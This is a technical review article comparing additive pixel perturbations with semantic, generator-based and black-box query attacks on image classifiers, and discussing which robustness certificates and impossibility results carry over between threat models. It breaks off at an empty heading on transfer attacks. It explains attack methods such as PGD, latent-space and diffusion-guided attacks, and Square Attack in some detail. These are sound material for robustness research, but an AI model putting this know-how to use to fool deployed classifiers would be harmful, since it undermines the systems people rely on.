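# Semantic and black-box adversarial attacks compared with additive pixel perturbations, and which robustness guarantees survive

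## What does the standard model of an adversarial attack assume?

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine learning system give a wrong answer. In the best-known cases, the input is a photograph that a classifier (a program that assigns each image one label from a fixed list) labels correctly. An attacker changes the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the classifier then gives the picture a different label. Szegedy and colleagues described this effect in neural networks in 2013. Most research since then has assumed an attacker who sees both the image and the model and adds a small vector of numbers to the image.

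Attackers can also rotate a picture, shift its colours or have a generative network edit it. They may have to choose a change before they know which image it will be applied to, or without any access to the model. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) gave the example of someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally and has to get it past an automated copyright filter. That person can crop the video or re-film a television screen, because viewers who want to watch the fight will put up with obvious changes. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that papers on defence had mostly studied toy games with no specific security concern behind them. Even if that conclusion goes too far, a theorem about small added vectors needs to be checked again before anyone applies it to a case like this.

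The threat model needs checking. It defines what an attacker knows, what they may change, and by how much. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat it as part of the defence, because without one no experiment could refute the claim that a system is robust.

### The norm ball

A classifier h predicts the label of an image x, a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, whose true label is y. A loss function L(h(x), y) measures how badly the classifier's output fits the true label, so training lowers the loss and an attacker tries to raise it. In the standard model, the attacker chooses an additive perturbation, a vector δ, and submits x + δ. The norm of δ may not exceed a bound ε, so the permitted inputs form a ball of radius ε around x. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, the ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, and the ℓ0 "norm"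 counts how many values change.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the commonly used ℓ∞ radii as 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour images in ten classes, and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. Image files usually store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so a radius of 8/255 lets each value change by at most eight levels. Carlini and colleagues spell out the assumption that changes this small don't alter an image's true label. Under that assumption, nobody has to inspect the altered images one by one.

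Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned this picture into a quantity that one can train against:

E over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(h(x + δ), y) ]

Adversarial training looks for model parameters that make the average worst-case loss over images small. An image's worst-case loss is the highest loss that any permitted δ can cause on it.

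The usual way to approximate the inner maximum is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a point in the ball, computes how the loss changes with each pixel value, and moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If the result is outside the ball, PGD projects it back in, and then it repeats the process. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on individual images and found that the final losses were close together, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

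A conjecture about attacks does not prove that any model is robust. Researchers report robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a classifier still labels correctly under the attack considered. Across 98 CIFAR-10 models trained to resist attack, Bunzel reports a mean accuracy of 87.49% on unaltered images and 53.44% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks. The second figure can only be too high, because a stronger attack may find errors that these four missed. The model that Bunzel names as the most robust on CIFAR-10 scored 75.28% under AutoAttack. The public leaderboard RobustBench now ranks it second, with a best known robust accuracy of 73.10%, after an attack adapted to the model found more errors than AutoAttack did.

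A certificate is a proof, sometimes holding only with a stated confidence, that no change in a given set alters the prediction, so h(x′) = h(x) for every input x′ those changes can produce. No later attack can weaken a valid certificate, but the certificate does not show that the original prediction was correct, and it does not cover changes outside the set.

### Any change can be written as an addition

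To cover rotations and the rest, replace x + δ with a general form:

x̃ = g(x, δ)

Here g is a generator, any function, such as a formula or a neural network, that takes an input and a parameter δ and returns a changed input. The additive attack is the case g(x, δ) = x + δ. For a rotation, δ is an angle. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2019) uses this form with a network that edits faces, and contrasts it with "linear, additive techniques". From here on, a semantic attack is one that picks δ so that the changed input keeps its true label but the classifier mislabels it.

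The contrast with additive techniques is easy to misread. Take any generator at all and define

δ′ = g(x, δ) − x

Then x + δ′ = g(x, δ), exactly. A rotated photograph is the original photograph plus a vector, namely the difference between the two. So the word "additive" on its own rules nothing out, and the work in the standard model is done by the bound on the vector's size. The thing to compare between two threat models is the perturbation set, the collection of changed inputs that each allows for a given x:

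S(x) = { g(x, δ) : δ in Δ }

where Δ is the set of permitted parameters. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, describe attacks this way, with the norm ball as one common choice of S(x). Learning theory goes further still. *Adversarially Robust Learning*, a 2022 paper on *Adversarially Robust Learning*, lets the set be any function whatever from inputs to sets of inputs.

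A brightness change shows how such a set differs from a ball. Suppose the attacker multiplies every pixel value by the same number c, between 0.8 and 1.2. At c = 1.2, a dark pixel at 0.1 rises by 0.02, while a bright one at 0.8 rises by 0.16, or about 41/255, which puts the image well outside the ball of radius 8/255. The equivalent additive vector, (c − 1)x, is a faint copy of the image, so its direction varies from one photograph to the next, but the ball has the same shape around every image. An additive attacker can set each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values separately, while this attacker controls only c, so the permitted images lie on a short line segment.

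Geometric changes produce even larger ℓ∞ distances. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel changes some values from 0 to 1 along any sharp edge between black and white. That distance is about 32 times the usual radius, yet few people would notice the change. In *TSS*, Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2021) also observe that semantic transformations in general have few parameters and large norms. They report that random brightness changes within ±40% cut the accuracy of a strong ImageNet classifier from 74.4% to 21.8%, which shows that an attack of this kind can require little skill.

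### The map, the limit and the information

A threat model of this general kind involves three separate choices, and papers often vary two of them at once.

An attack model specifies, among other things, the map g and a limit on δ. The limit's units depend on the map, such as steps in pixel value for an additive attack or degrees for a rotation. For a generative network, the limit may apply in the latent space, which contains the internal codes the network turns into images. Wong and Kolter use the set {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}, where z is the code. The allowed codes form a norm ball, but no fixed factor converts its radius ε into a pixel limit such as 8/255.

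The remaining choice is what the attacker knows about the model and about the particular input. Researchers usually grade knowledge of the model. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) gives the customary scale, from white-box (full access to the model and its defences) through gray-box and black-box to no-box. This scale does not cover whether the attacker sees the input. An attacker with every weight of the model might still have to choose δ before seeing the image.

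In an input-aware attack, δ may depend on the particular input. In a distribution-only attack, the attacker fixes δ, or draws it at random, knowing only the input distribution. An attack should be classified by δ, the generator's parameter, rather than by the rewritten vector δ′. For example, an attacker who brightens every image by 20% uses the same δ for all of them, but δ′ = (c − 1)x differs for each image x, so classifying the attack by δ′ would wrongly make it input-aware.

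The general form still assumes, as the old model did, that the attacker must start from a given image. Gilmer and colleagues list this as a separate choice, since some attackers can submit any input that looks unsuspicious or carries some payload. Attackers' goals also differ, since some need one specific wrong label and others need only an error of any kind. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing success rates across threat models for reasons like these. For example, a 90% success rate for rotations and a 60% rate for pixel changes would not show that rotations are the greater danger.

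### Two objectives

The difference between the two kinds of attacker comes down to the order of two operations. For the input-aware attacker, the relevant quantity is the average over inputs of the worst loss:

A = E over (x, y) of [ max over δ in Δ of L(h(g(x, δ)), y) ]

The distribution-only attacker has to choose δ first, and so obtains the worst, over one δ, of the average loss:

B = max over δ in Δ of [ E over (x, y) of L(h(g(x, δ)), y) ]

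The most common attack of the second type is the universal perturbation, a single δ applied to every input. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) describes it as an ordinary perturbation with the added constraint of being "input-independent".

A is never smaller than B. For any fixed parameter δ₀, the loss on each input is at most the loss from the worst δ for that input, so the average loss under δ₀ is at most A. B is the average loss for one such δ₀, so it is also at most A. Drawing δ at random without looking at the input cannot raise the average loss above B, because the expected loss is then an average over fixed choices of δ, each of which gives an average loss of at most B.

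A and B are equal when one parameter is the worst choice for almost every input. Otherwise the gap can be large. Suppose there are 100 equally likely images and 100 possible values of δ, and each value fools the classifier on exactly one image, a different one each time. If an error counts as a loss of 1, then A = 1 and B = 0.01, so robust accuracy is zero against the attacker who sees the image and 99% against the one who does not. The inequality gives only the direction of the gap, and its size has to be measured in experiments on real models. The inequality also applies to true maxima, which an attack may not find. If PGD gets stuck on individual images, a measured input-aware attack may come out weaker than a universal one because the search failed.

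### What carries over

When a threat model changes, taking options away from the attacker preserves guarantees but can void impossibility results, and adding options does the reverse. Access to information counts as an option, because an attacker who sees the input can always ignore it.

A robustness guarantee covers every permitted attack, so it also holds for any subset of those attacks. For example, a certificate for rotations up to 30 degrees also covers rotations up to 10 degrees. Similarly, robustness against an attacker with full knowledge of the model implies robustness against one without it but, as Carlini and colleagues point out, the reverse is not true.

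An impossibility result depends on some permitted attack that defeats every classifier of a certain kind, so it still holds if more attacks are permitted but may fail if fewer are. Tsipras and colleagues proved in 2019 that accuracy and ℓ∞ robustness conflict for certain data distributions, a result that *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (Tai, 2026) takes as a precursor. The attacker in the 2019 proof pushes the features of each input away from its true class. An attacker who must choose a single push in advance cannot do this for both classes, so the proof no longer applies, though another proof might reach the same conclusion.

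The rule applies only when one set of options contains the other, and usually neither a generator's perturbation set nor a norm ball contains the other. In the brightness example, the ball of radius 8/255 includes images in which one pixel is lighter and its neighbour darker, which no rescaling can produce. Rescaling by 20%, in turn, changes bright pixels by far more than 8/255. A certificate for one set therefore gives no certificate for the other, and an impossibility proof does not transfer either. An ℓ∞ certificate does cover a transformation mild enough to stay inside the ball. Pixel values never exceed 1, so rescaling by at most 3% changes no value by more than 0.03, which is just under 8/255. At 20%, the certificate applies only to very dark images.

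Separate certificates for each set do not cover an attacker who combines them. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, proved this for greyscale images, with an attacker who may rescale the brightness of the whole image by up to a fraction ε₂ and then alter each pixel by up to a smaller amount ε₁. If any pixel is brighter than ε₁/ε₂, combining the two steps can produce images that neither can produce alone. With ε₁ = 8/255 and ε₂ = 0.2, the threshold is about 0.16, and nearly every ordinary photograph has a pixel brighter than that.

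Carlini and colleagues accept that ℓp robustness does not imply robustness under more realistic threat models, but say that a lack of ℓp robustness "almost certainly" implies a lack of robustness under those models too. The first claim holds because realistic attacks can include changes outside the ℓp ball. The second is an empirical assumption, which is reasonable when the realistic attacker can also make small pixel changes. It has no logical support when the attacker can only rotate the camera, since a model could fail badly under small pixel changes and still classify every rotated image correctly.

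## How does an attack through a generator work, and when is it a fair test?

A generator's parameter δ may be a single angle or, for an image-generating network, thousands of numbers, none of which corresponds to a particular pixel. In every case the attacker searches in much the same way, by producing the changed image g(x, δ), running the classifier on it, and adjusting δ to raise the loss.

When the generator and the classifier are both differentiable, the chain rule gives the direction of the adjustment:

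∇_δ L = Jᵀ ∇_x̃ L

The vector ∇_x̃ L is the pixel gradient that PGD uses, taken at the changed image. J is the generator's Jacobian matrix, which gives the rate at which each pixel value changes with each entry of δ. For an additive perturbation, J is the identity matrix and the formula reduces to ordinary PGD. The attacker therefore needs only one addition to PGD, a differentiable generator. If δ is short enough to try values one by one, the generator doesn't have to be differentiable.

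### Closed-form changes

For the brightness change g(x, c) = cx, J is the image x itself. The gradient is a single number, the sum over all pixels of the pixel value times the matching entry of ∇_x̃ L, and its sign shows whether to brighten or darken. Few attackers would compute it for only one parameter, because they can try fifty values of c between 0.8 and 1.2 and keep the one that gives the highest loss. A grid search often works better than a gradient search for rotations too, because the loss can rise and fall several times as the angle grows, and a gradient search may stop at a lower peak.

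Colour attacks have more parameters. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) tested three of them. The simplest, from 2018, shifts the hue and saturation of every pixel and leaves brightness unchanged, so δ is a pair of numbers. Natural Color Fool (NCF) divides the image into segments and recolours each according to a realistic distribution of colours. cAdv changes the colour hints that it feeds to an existing colourisation network, so it cannot be written as a closed formula.

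The simplest of these changes preserve the label only if δ is limited. A slightly tilted 6 is still a 6, but after half a turn it is a 9, and a large enough hue shift makes a lemon look like a lime. The range of permitted angles or hues limits the change as ε does for the pixel ball, and somebody has to choose that range by looking at pictures.

### Attribute editors

People also change how they look by putting on glasses or growing a moustache, and no short formula produces these changes in a photograph. Joshi and colleagues used networks that edit faces. Their main editor, the Fader Network, has an encoder that compresses a face into a code and a decoder that rebuilds the face from the code plus a few numbers for attributes such as age. Another network is trained to predict the attributes from the code, while the encoder is trained to make those predictions fail. The decoder must therefore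 rely on the attribute numbers, so changing a number afterwards changes that attribute in the picture.

Here δ is the list of attribute numbers. The attack uses a loss adapted from an earlier pixel attack by Carlini and Wagner:

max(0, f_i − max over t ≠ i of f_t)

where f_i is the classifier's score for the original label and f_t its score for another label. The attacker lowers this loss, which is positive as long as the original label leads and reaches zero when another one catches up. (Joshi and colleagues print the two terms in the opposite order, which would make the loss zero before the attack began.) At each step, the attacker edits the face, classifies it, and passes the gradient back through the classifier and the decoder to the attribute numbers. Adam, a standard optimiser, updates them, and the loop stops when the label flips or the steps run out. Both networks keep their weights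 throughout. To keep the images valid, the attack confines each attribute number to between −3 and 3.

Joshi and colleagues attacked a classifier that labels faces in the CelebA collection as male or female, using 500 randomly chosen test images and full access to the classifier. They report its accuracy as 99.7% in the main text but 95.6% in the appendix. For comparison, they drew ten random attribute settings for each image and kept the one with the highest loss. The table gives the classifier's remaining accuracy, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

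| Editor | Attributes under the attacker's control | Optimised attack | Worst of ten random settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fader Network, one attribute | eyeglasses | 52% | 89% |
| | age | 35% | 96% |
| | nose shape | 14% | 90% |
| Fader Network, three attributes | eyeglasses, chubbiness, pale skin | 3% | 89% |
| | age, chubbiness, pale skin | 1% | 81% |
| | eyeglasses, age, smiling | 3% | 87% |
| Three single-attribute networks in a row | eyeglasses, age, nose shape | 18% | 55.6% |
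| | age, nose shape, eye shape | 20% | 93% |
| AttGAN, another face editor | eyeglasses, age, pale skin, moustache, hair colour | 70.4% | 32.8% |
| | the same five plus eyebrows | 39.4% | 40.4% |

Editing one attribute cut accuracy to between 14% and 52%, and editing three with a jointly trained editor cut it to between 1% and 3%. One sentence in the paper calls single-attribute attacks more powerful, but they reduced accuracy less in these results. For a second classifier, which judged age, accuracy fell to between 48% and 70% with one attribute and between 7% and 28% with three.

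The chained networks fit less neatly. An attacker who controls glasses, age and nose shape should do at least as well as one who controls only the nose, since the first attacker could leave glasses and age alone. But the chain lowered accuracy to 18%, while the nose network alone lowered it to 14%. Each network in the chain has to rebuild the whole face, and Joshi and colleagues found that the repeated rebuilding blurred the images, so the chain can't exactly reproduce the nose edit. Searching over three attributes may also have been harder than searching over one.

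The random settings serve as a control. With the Fader Networks, the classifier still got most faces right even at the worst of ten random settings, which suggests that rebuilding a face does little harm by itself and that the optimiser found rare, damaging combinations. With AttGAN and five attributes, the optimiser did much worse than random sampling. Accuracy was 32.8% under ten random draws and 70.4% under the optimised attack. Since the random settings come from the same permitted set, the true worst-case accuracy is at most 32.8%, and the optimiser failed to find settings that damaging. Adding eyebrows as a sixth attribute lowered accuracy under the optimised attack by 31 points, but it is unclear how much of the drop came from the extra attribute and how much from a luckier search. With six attributes, the two methods differ by only five images out of 500.

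To isolate the effect of the number of parameters, Joshi and colleagues built a toy problem from 100-pixel digit images, with a small network that separated the digits 0–4 from 5–9 at 99.6% accuracy. One attacker could add any mixture of k fixed patterns to the image. Another could only rescale the amount of each pattern already in the image, which is closer to what an editor does. Accuracy fell under both attacks as k grew, and the additive attack lowered it more at every k. This seems reasonable, since rescaling cannot introduce a pattern that the image lacks. Joshi and colleagues also proved an error bound for the additive case in which k replaces the number of pixels.

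### A pixel budget of 1.74

Joshi and colleagues then compared their attack with pixel attacks on the same face classifier. To make the comparison fair, they set the pixel attacks' ℓ∞ radius to 1.74, the largest distance their own multi-attribute edits had produced. Their appendix says they scaled pixel values to between −1 and 1, so 1.74 is 87% of the full range. That is about 222/255, or nearly 28 times the usual radius of 8/255.

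| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method (one step) | 91.6% |
| Rotations and shifts, by grid search | 41.0% |
| PGD | 26.2% |
| Best single-attribute edit | 14.0% |
| Best multi-attribute edit | 1.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner pixel attack | 0.0% |

The attribute editor only appears to beat PGD. Drawing a dark spectacle frame over bright skin can make the ℓ∞ distance very large while leaving most of the face unchanged, but a pixel attacker with the same allowance can change every pixel by that much. With 87% of the range, the attacker can turn every face in the test set into the same blank grey rectangle, because no pixel value is further than half the range from mid-grey. Any label the classifier gives that rectangle is wrong for every face of the other class.

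The true worst-case accuracy therefore cannot exceed the share of the larger class. For it to be 91.6%, more than nine in ten faces would have to be of one sex. The measured figure is so high because a single large gradient step is a poor way to search for adversarial examples, and the lead over PGD probably has a similar cause. The comparison supports the narrower conclusion that changing a few attributes can break a classifier that was nearly perfect on unaltered faces, if the original labels are still correct for the edited faces.

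### Searching a latent space

An attribute editor starts from a photograph, whereas *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) uses a network to generate the whole image. Its example is an attacker who makes a new stop sign instead of putting stickers on an old one. The new sign's font and size may differ, as long as drivers still recognise it as a stop sign.

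They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to draw images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. Theirs took two inputs, a random code z and a label y, so that g(z, 3) should be a picture of a 3 for any z. The code z plays the part of δ. To make a picture of class y that the classifier f takes for class y′, the attacker looks for a z that lowers the sum of three terms:

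- −log f(y′ | g(z, y)), which is small when the classifier is confident in the wrong label;
- λ₁ times the average over i of max(|z_i − z⁰_i| − ε, 0), which charges the attacker for moving any entry of the code more than ε from a random starting code z⁰;
- −λ₂ log c(y | g(z, y)), which is small when a separate classifier c, trained along with the generator, still recognises the intended class.

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the terms. Without the second term, the search might end at the same picture every time. A variant of the attack adds a small amount of pixel noise to the finished picture, combining both kinds of perturbation.

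Song and colleagues suggest why such codes are easy to find. Suppose the classifier's score, as a function of the code, is roughly linear near z⁰, with slopes w₁ to w_m. Moving each of the m entries by ε in the direction that helps the attack changes the score by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_m|). This sum grows with the number of entries, so the total change can be large even when each move is small. The same argument has long been used to explain pixel attacks, with pixels in place of code entries.

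Only the third term directly protects the label, and it relies on another neural network, which can also be wrong. *AT-GAN* (2019) objects that an image that c classifies correctly may not look realistic to a person.

### Guided diffusion

Most recent attacks of this kind use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each of many steps until a clean image remains. The attacker can choose δ to be the starting noise, the encoded text prompt, or a series of small changes made during denoising.

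*ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) pushes the image towards a chosen wrong label y′ while a diffusion model generates it. At each step, the model moves the noisy image towards a clean picture of the true class, and the attack then adds a small multiple of the gradient of log p(y′ | x), where p is the target classifier's probability. Huang and Tang argue that later denoising steps remove much of what looks like noise and leave changes that fit the picture. To make the image resemble a given photograph, the method finds the regions of the photograph that matter most to the classifier's correct answer and blends them back in at every step. After all 1,000 steps, it adjusts the starting noise in the direction of the wrong label and repeats, for three rounds in total.

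On 1,000 ImageNet samples, this attack produced the chosen wrong label 97.6% of the time on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and 88.7% of the time on a vision transformer. PGD reached 94.4% and 86.4%, so the gain was modest against a known model. It was larger against models the attacker had not used.

In *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) start from a photograph and change its code, the noise from which Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, would reproduce it. They find this code by running the denoising backwards. The model is so sensitive to the code that slight changes can cause "severe semantic drift", turning the picture into a different one. Before attacking, they therefore train a small set of extra weights on that single photograph until the model reproduces it even from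 a disturbed code. They then run ten rounds of gradient steps on the code, keeping it within 0.4 of its original values, and make further adjustments during the last ten denoising steps.

The resulting images fooled ResNet-50 99.7% of the time, compared with 88.3% for ACA, an earlier diffusion attack. Jiang and colleagues also had the model reproduce the photographs with the extra weights but without any attack. Their test classifiers averaged 7.60% error on these copies and 6.83% on the original photographs, so very little of the attack's success can come from the generator's own flaws. Every paper of this kind should report such a base rate, because Song and colleagues define an unrestricted adversarial example as any realistic image that the classifier gets wrong, which includes its ordinary mistakes.

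Jiang and colleagues also tried a single objective that rewarded misclassification and penalised distance from the original. As they raised the penalty, the images stayed closer to the original but the attack succeeded less often. At low penalties, the optimiser caused misclassification by damaging the image.

In *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a related problem in images generated from text alone. An attacker who passes gradients back through every denoising step searches for codes that make the generator and classifier together give the wrong answer, and either one may be at fault. If the instruction asks for a dog but the generator draws something else from the code, the classifier can be right to report no dog. To avoid this, Hu and colleagues predict the finished image roughly, in one to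 four large denoising steps, and take the gradient through this shortcut. They also limit how far the attacked denoising path may stray from the path the generator would have taken on its own.

### Whether the label survived

Suppose an attack changes the classifier's answer on a share s of its attempts, and the intended label is still correct for a share q of those images. The attack's real success rate is s × q. The standard model assumes q = 1 because the ball is small. That assumption isn't guaranteed to hold for images from a generator, so q must be measured.

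Song and colleagues showed each generated image to five paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and took the majority answer as the true label. Workers could also reject an image as belonging to no class. On ordinary handwritten digits, the majority was right 99.6% of the time, so the procedure adds few errors.

The first targets were two digit classifiers with certificates against pixel changes of up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The certificates guaranteed that no attack within that limit could succeed on more than 35.0% of digits for the first classifier, or 5.8% for the second. Song and colleagues made 1,000 images per digit, all of which the target classifier got wrong by construction, so s was 100%. The workers confirmed the intended digit in 86.6% of cases for the first classifier and 88.8% for the second. Song and colleagues point out that the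 certificates remained valid because they don't cover these images.

The workers agreed less often on images meant to show a 1 than they did overall, only 48.3% of the time for one classifier and 57.3% for the other. About half of the apparent successes on that digit were therefore bad drawings. Without the workers' checks, the reported success rate would have been 100% for every digit.

Against networks that had undergone adversarial training, the confirmed success rate was 85.2% on handwritten digits, 84.2% on photographed house numbers and 91.1% on CelebA faces. The best pixel attacks that Song and colleagues list for comparison succeeded on 10.4%, 59.9% and 20.5%, respectively. They warn that the figures are not directly comparable, because the pixel attackers could make only small changes to each image but could aim for any wrong label. The generator attack's success rates also apply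 only if the defender never responds. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) reports that standard adversarial training quickly defends against this attack, whose generator stays fixed.

Joshi and colleagues report no such labelling, although their edits call for it. They concede that attributes cannot be separated perfectly, so a slider for age or nose shape may also make a face look more masculine or more feminine. The AttGAN attacks could add a moustache to a face while the classifier's task was to decide whether the person was a woman. Human judges may therefore have given the same answers as the classifier in some unknown share of the drop to 1%. The main results for the two 2025 diffusion attacks with the highest success rates above (Huang and Tang; Jiang and colleagues) use automated measures of image quality, so q is unknown for them too.

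The gap has a practical reason. Song and colleagues chose digits and faces because workers find them easy, and avoided even the ten classes of CIFAR-10 as too ambiguous. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them dog breeds. A yes-or-no question about the intended class would be easier, but workers would still need to know what a Norwich terrier looks like, for example. Hu and colleagues address part of the problem by using the label hierarchy to decide which wrong answers differ enough in meaning to count as a successful attack.

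### What perceptual distances measure

Instead of using human judges, many papers report a perceptual distance between the original and the attacked image. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and equals 1 for identical images. LPIPS compares the internal activations that the two images produce in a neural network, and equals 0 for identical images. Jiang and colleagues report an LPIPS of 0.23 and an SSIM of 0.69 for their strongest attack. When they changed the encoded prompt instead of the image code, LPIPS fell to 0.09 and SSIM rose to 0.82, but the attack fooled fewer unseen models.

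These numbers are hard to compare across papers. For cAdv, the attack that alters colour hints, Jiang and colleagues measured an SSIM of 0.98 and an LPIPS of 0.15, while Huang and Tang measured 0.71 and 0.246. Different settings and target classifiers may explain the gap, but the same attack can meet a threshold such as "SSIM above 0.8" in one paper and miss it in another.

A small distance also doesn't guarantee that the label stays the same. One short stroke can turn a 3 into an 8 while leaving most of the picture unchanged. Tilting a digit by a few degrees moves most of its edges, but it is still the same digit.

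Fazlija and colleagues tested how well automated measures predict human judgement. They ran six attacks against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, using 2,966 ImageNet photographs, and collected ratings from 346 people who had passed checks for colour vision, comprehension and attention. Each person rated 50 unmodified and 50 attacked photographs, in random order, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The last column below combines each attack's ranks on eight automated measures, and the best possible score is 40.

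| Attack | Fooled the classifier | Rating of attacked images | Rating of real images | Automated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shift | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 21 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 19 |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 31 |
| DiffAttack (diffusion) | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 21 |
| AdvPP (diffusion) | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 17 |
| ACA (diffusion) | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 11 |

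To count as imperceptible, an attack's images had to have an average rating within 0.2 of that for real photographs. The smallest gap, for AdvPP, was 1.11. The automated measures ranked the attacks in nearly the reverse order of people's ratings. NCF, whose garish recolouring people noticed most, got the best score, and the two diffusion attacks with the smallest gaps got the worst. Even the measure that best matched people's ratings rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with them on individual images. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that can read images, was a rough guide to people's judgements for four of the attacks, but it recognised only 29% of the AdvPP images as modified.

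The target classifier's adversarial training may have made the images worse, because it forces an attacker to make larger changes. Fazlija and colleagues note that the sample images in the original papers look less distorted than theirs. The ratings therefore show that a good automated score is poor evidence that an image looks natural, but not that these attacks are equally visible against an ordinary network.

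The raters judged whether an image looked modified but did not say what it depicted. Fazlija and colleagues' own definition of an unrestricted adversarial example requires that people give the changed image the same label as before and find it about as real as the originals. Song and colleagues require images to be realistic but not to match real ones closely, and their images would have failed the stricter test. Workers asked to pick the synthetic image out of a pair succeeded 76.8% of the time for one certified classifier and 78.2% for the other, compared with 50% for guessing. Pixel attacks with budgets large enough to fool the classifiers about as often were even easier to spot, at 92.9% and 87.6%.

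Which test is fair depends on the attacker's situation. Someone streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter doesn't care if viewers notice odd colours, but someone submitting a doctored photograph to a human reviewer does. In both cases, the image's correct label must stay the same, or the classifier has made no mistake. The ACA images show how the two tests differ. They had one of the smaller gaps in the ratings, yet Fazlija and colleagues describe them as entirely new pictures that only vaguely resemble the originals, with the main object often drawn abstractly.

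### When the classifier should have changed its answer

A flawed test can also overstate robustness. If a permitted change alters the true label, a classifier that keeps its original prediction is wrong, but an evaluation that reuses the original label will score it as robust.

In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this failure by changing images of handwritten digits within the ordinary pixel ball. The models had been trained, or even certified, to resist changes of that size, and they kept their original answers even when human labellers read a different digit. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that defences against the usual attacks can make this opposite error more common.

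A certificate for S(x) guarantees an error if S(x) contains an image x′ whose true label differs from that of x. The certificate proves that h(x′) = h(x), so the classifier must be wrong on at least one of the two images. Enlarging S(x) is therefore an improvement only while every image in the set has the same true label as x.

An attack through a generator can easily change an image's true label, because few generators indicate the setting at which the label changes. For example, rotating a 6 by half a turn produces a 9. A digit classifier trained to ignore every rotation must give both the same label, and an evaluation that still expects "6" after the rotation will count the answer "9" as a successful attack.

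## What is hidden from a black-box attacker, the model or the input?

Most of the attackers described so far could read the classifier's weights, and they worked on one particular picture at a time. An outsider who attacks a company's model usually can't read its weights. Such an attack is called black-box whether or not the attacker can see the input, so there are four cases, depending on whether the attacker has access to the weights and whether they have access to the input.

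| | Attacker sees the input | Attacker does not see the input |
|---|---|---|
| **Model known** | Gradient attacks such as PGD | Universal perturbation computed on the model itself |
| **Model hidden** | Query attacks and transfer attacks | Universal perturbation carried over from another model |

An attacker who can't see the input usually optimises a universal perturbation on a set of sample images and then applies it to other images.

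Someone who uploads a photograph to a moderated website sees the input but not the model, whereas someone who sticks a patterned film over the lens of a camera running a public model knows the model but not what the camera will film. Each can do things the other can't, so a robustness guarantee against one doesn't apply to the other.

### Query attacks

In a query attack, the attacker submits changed copies of an image to the model and uses the outputs to improve the change. Score-based attacks need the model's probability for each class, while decision-based attacks need only the predicted label.

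Scores let the attacker estimate a gradient that they cannot compute. They pick a random direction u, take a small step η along it and another step the opposite way, and query the model at both points. The difference between the two scores, divided by 2η, approximates the slope in that direction. Averaging over q random directions gives an estimate of the whole gradient:

ĝ = (1/q) Σ [ S(x + ηu_k) − S(x − ηu_k) ] / (2η) · u_k

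Here S is the score the attacker wants to raise. Each estimate requires 2q queries, after which the attacker takes a step as in PGD. The same method works through a generator. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used this estimate and five other score-based methods to change a diffusion model's latent codes instead of pixels.

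*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses no gradient estimates. The attack first adds vertical stripes one pixel wide, randomly shifting each stripe's colour values up or down by ε. It then repeatedly picks a random square in the image, resets the change inside it to +ε or −ε in each colour channel, and queries the model. If the correct label's lead over the next most likely label shrinks, the attack keeps the new square. Otherwise it restores the old values. The squares get smaller on a fixed schedule, and the search stops as soon as the model gives a wrong label.

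With ε = 0.05 (about 13/255) and up to 10,000 queries per image, this method failed on at most 0.3% of the ImageNet pictures that were correctly labelled, for each of three standard classifiers. It used an average of 31 to 197 queries, depending on the classifier. On ResNet-50, one of the three, it averaged 73 queries when it changed squares of pixels and 339 when it changed the same number of scattered pixels.

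On another classifier, VGG-16, the median number of queries was 1, so the opening stripes were enough for at least half of the pictures. The attacker draws those stripes without looking at the picture, so the first query is a distribution-only attack. From the second query on, δ depends on the picture, because the attacker keeps a square only if it helped on that picture. This would be true even if the attacker saw only the classifier's replies and never the pixels.

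A black-box attack is sometimes stronger than one with full access to the model. Andriushchenko and colleagues also attacked the adversarially trained digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, with an ℓ2 limit of 2.5. PGD, with full access and 100 restarts, reduced the classifier's accuracy to 36.0%, while the black-box Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%. PGD did badly because this model's gradients were a poor guide to its errors. AutoAttack, the set of attacks used for the leaderboard figures given earlier, includes Square Attack partly to catch this kind of failure.

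### Transfer attacks

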